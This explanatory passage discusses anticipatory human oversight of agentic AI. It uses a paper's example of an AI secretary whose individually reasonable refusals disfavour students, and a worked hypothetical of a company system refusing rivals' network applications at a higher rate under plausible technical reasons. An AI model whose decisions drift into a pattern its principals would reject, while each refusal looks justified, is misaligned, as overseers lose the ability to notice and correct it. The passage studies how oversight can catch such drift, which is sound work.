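Reviewing decisions one by one can fail even if the reviewer never tires. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an AI secretary that manages appointments for the head of a research group. Over a week, it declines many meetings, each for a good reason, such as an already full slot. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals go to them. The head considers supervising students one of her main duties and would object to this pattern, although she might have approved each refusal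 separately.

Baum and colleagues propose that, before the secretary starts work, she write down her purposes, the limits of its authority and the considerations it should respect. She should also list when it must hand a decision back to her, including when there are signs that its decisions as a whole are drifting. After each period she inspects what it did and revises these instructions. They expect the first version to be incomplete, because inspection will reveal commitments she hadn't thought to write down. The proposal is a philosophical account of what good oversight requires, and it leaves open how reliably an AI system would follow such instructions.

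For the battery company, a similar system might decide which other firms' devices can connect to its network. Suppose it refuses 20% of applications from partners and 30% from rivals, each time for a plausible technical reason. At first, the gap could be due to chance. A difference of this size would typically reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking it seriously, after about 150 applications from each group. By then the system would have refused about 45 applications from rivals, 15 more than at the partners' rate. The board could investigate at that point if it had asked in advance for a comparison of the two groups, but otherwise it would see only 75 refusals, each with a reasonable explanation.
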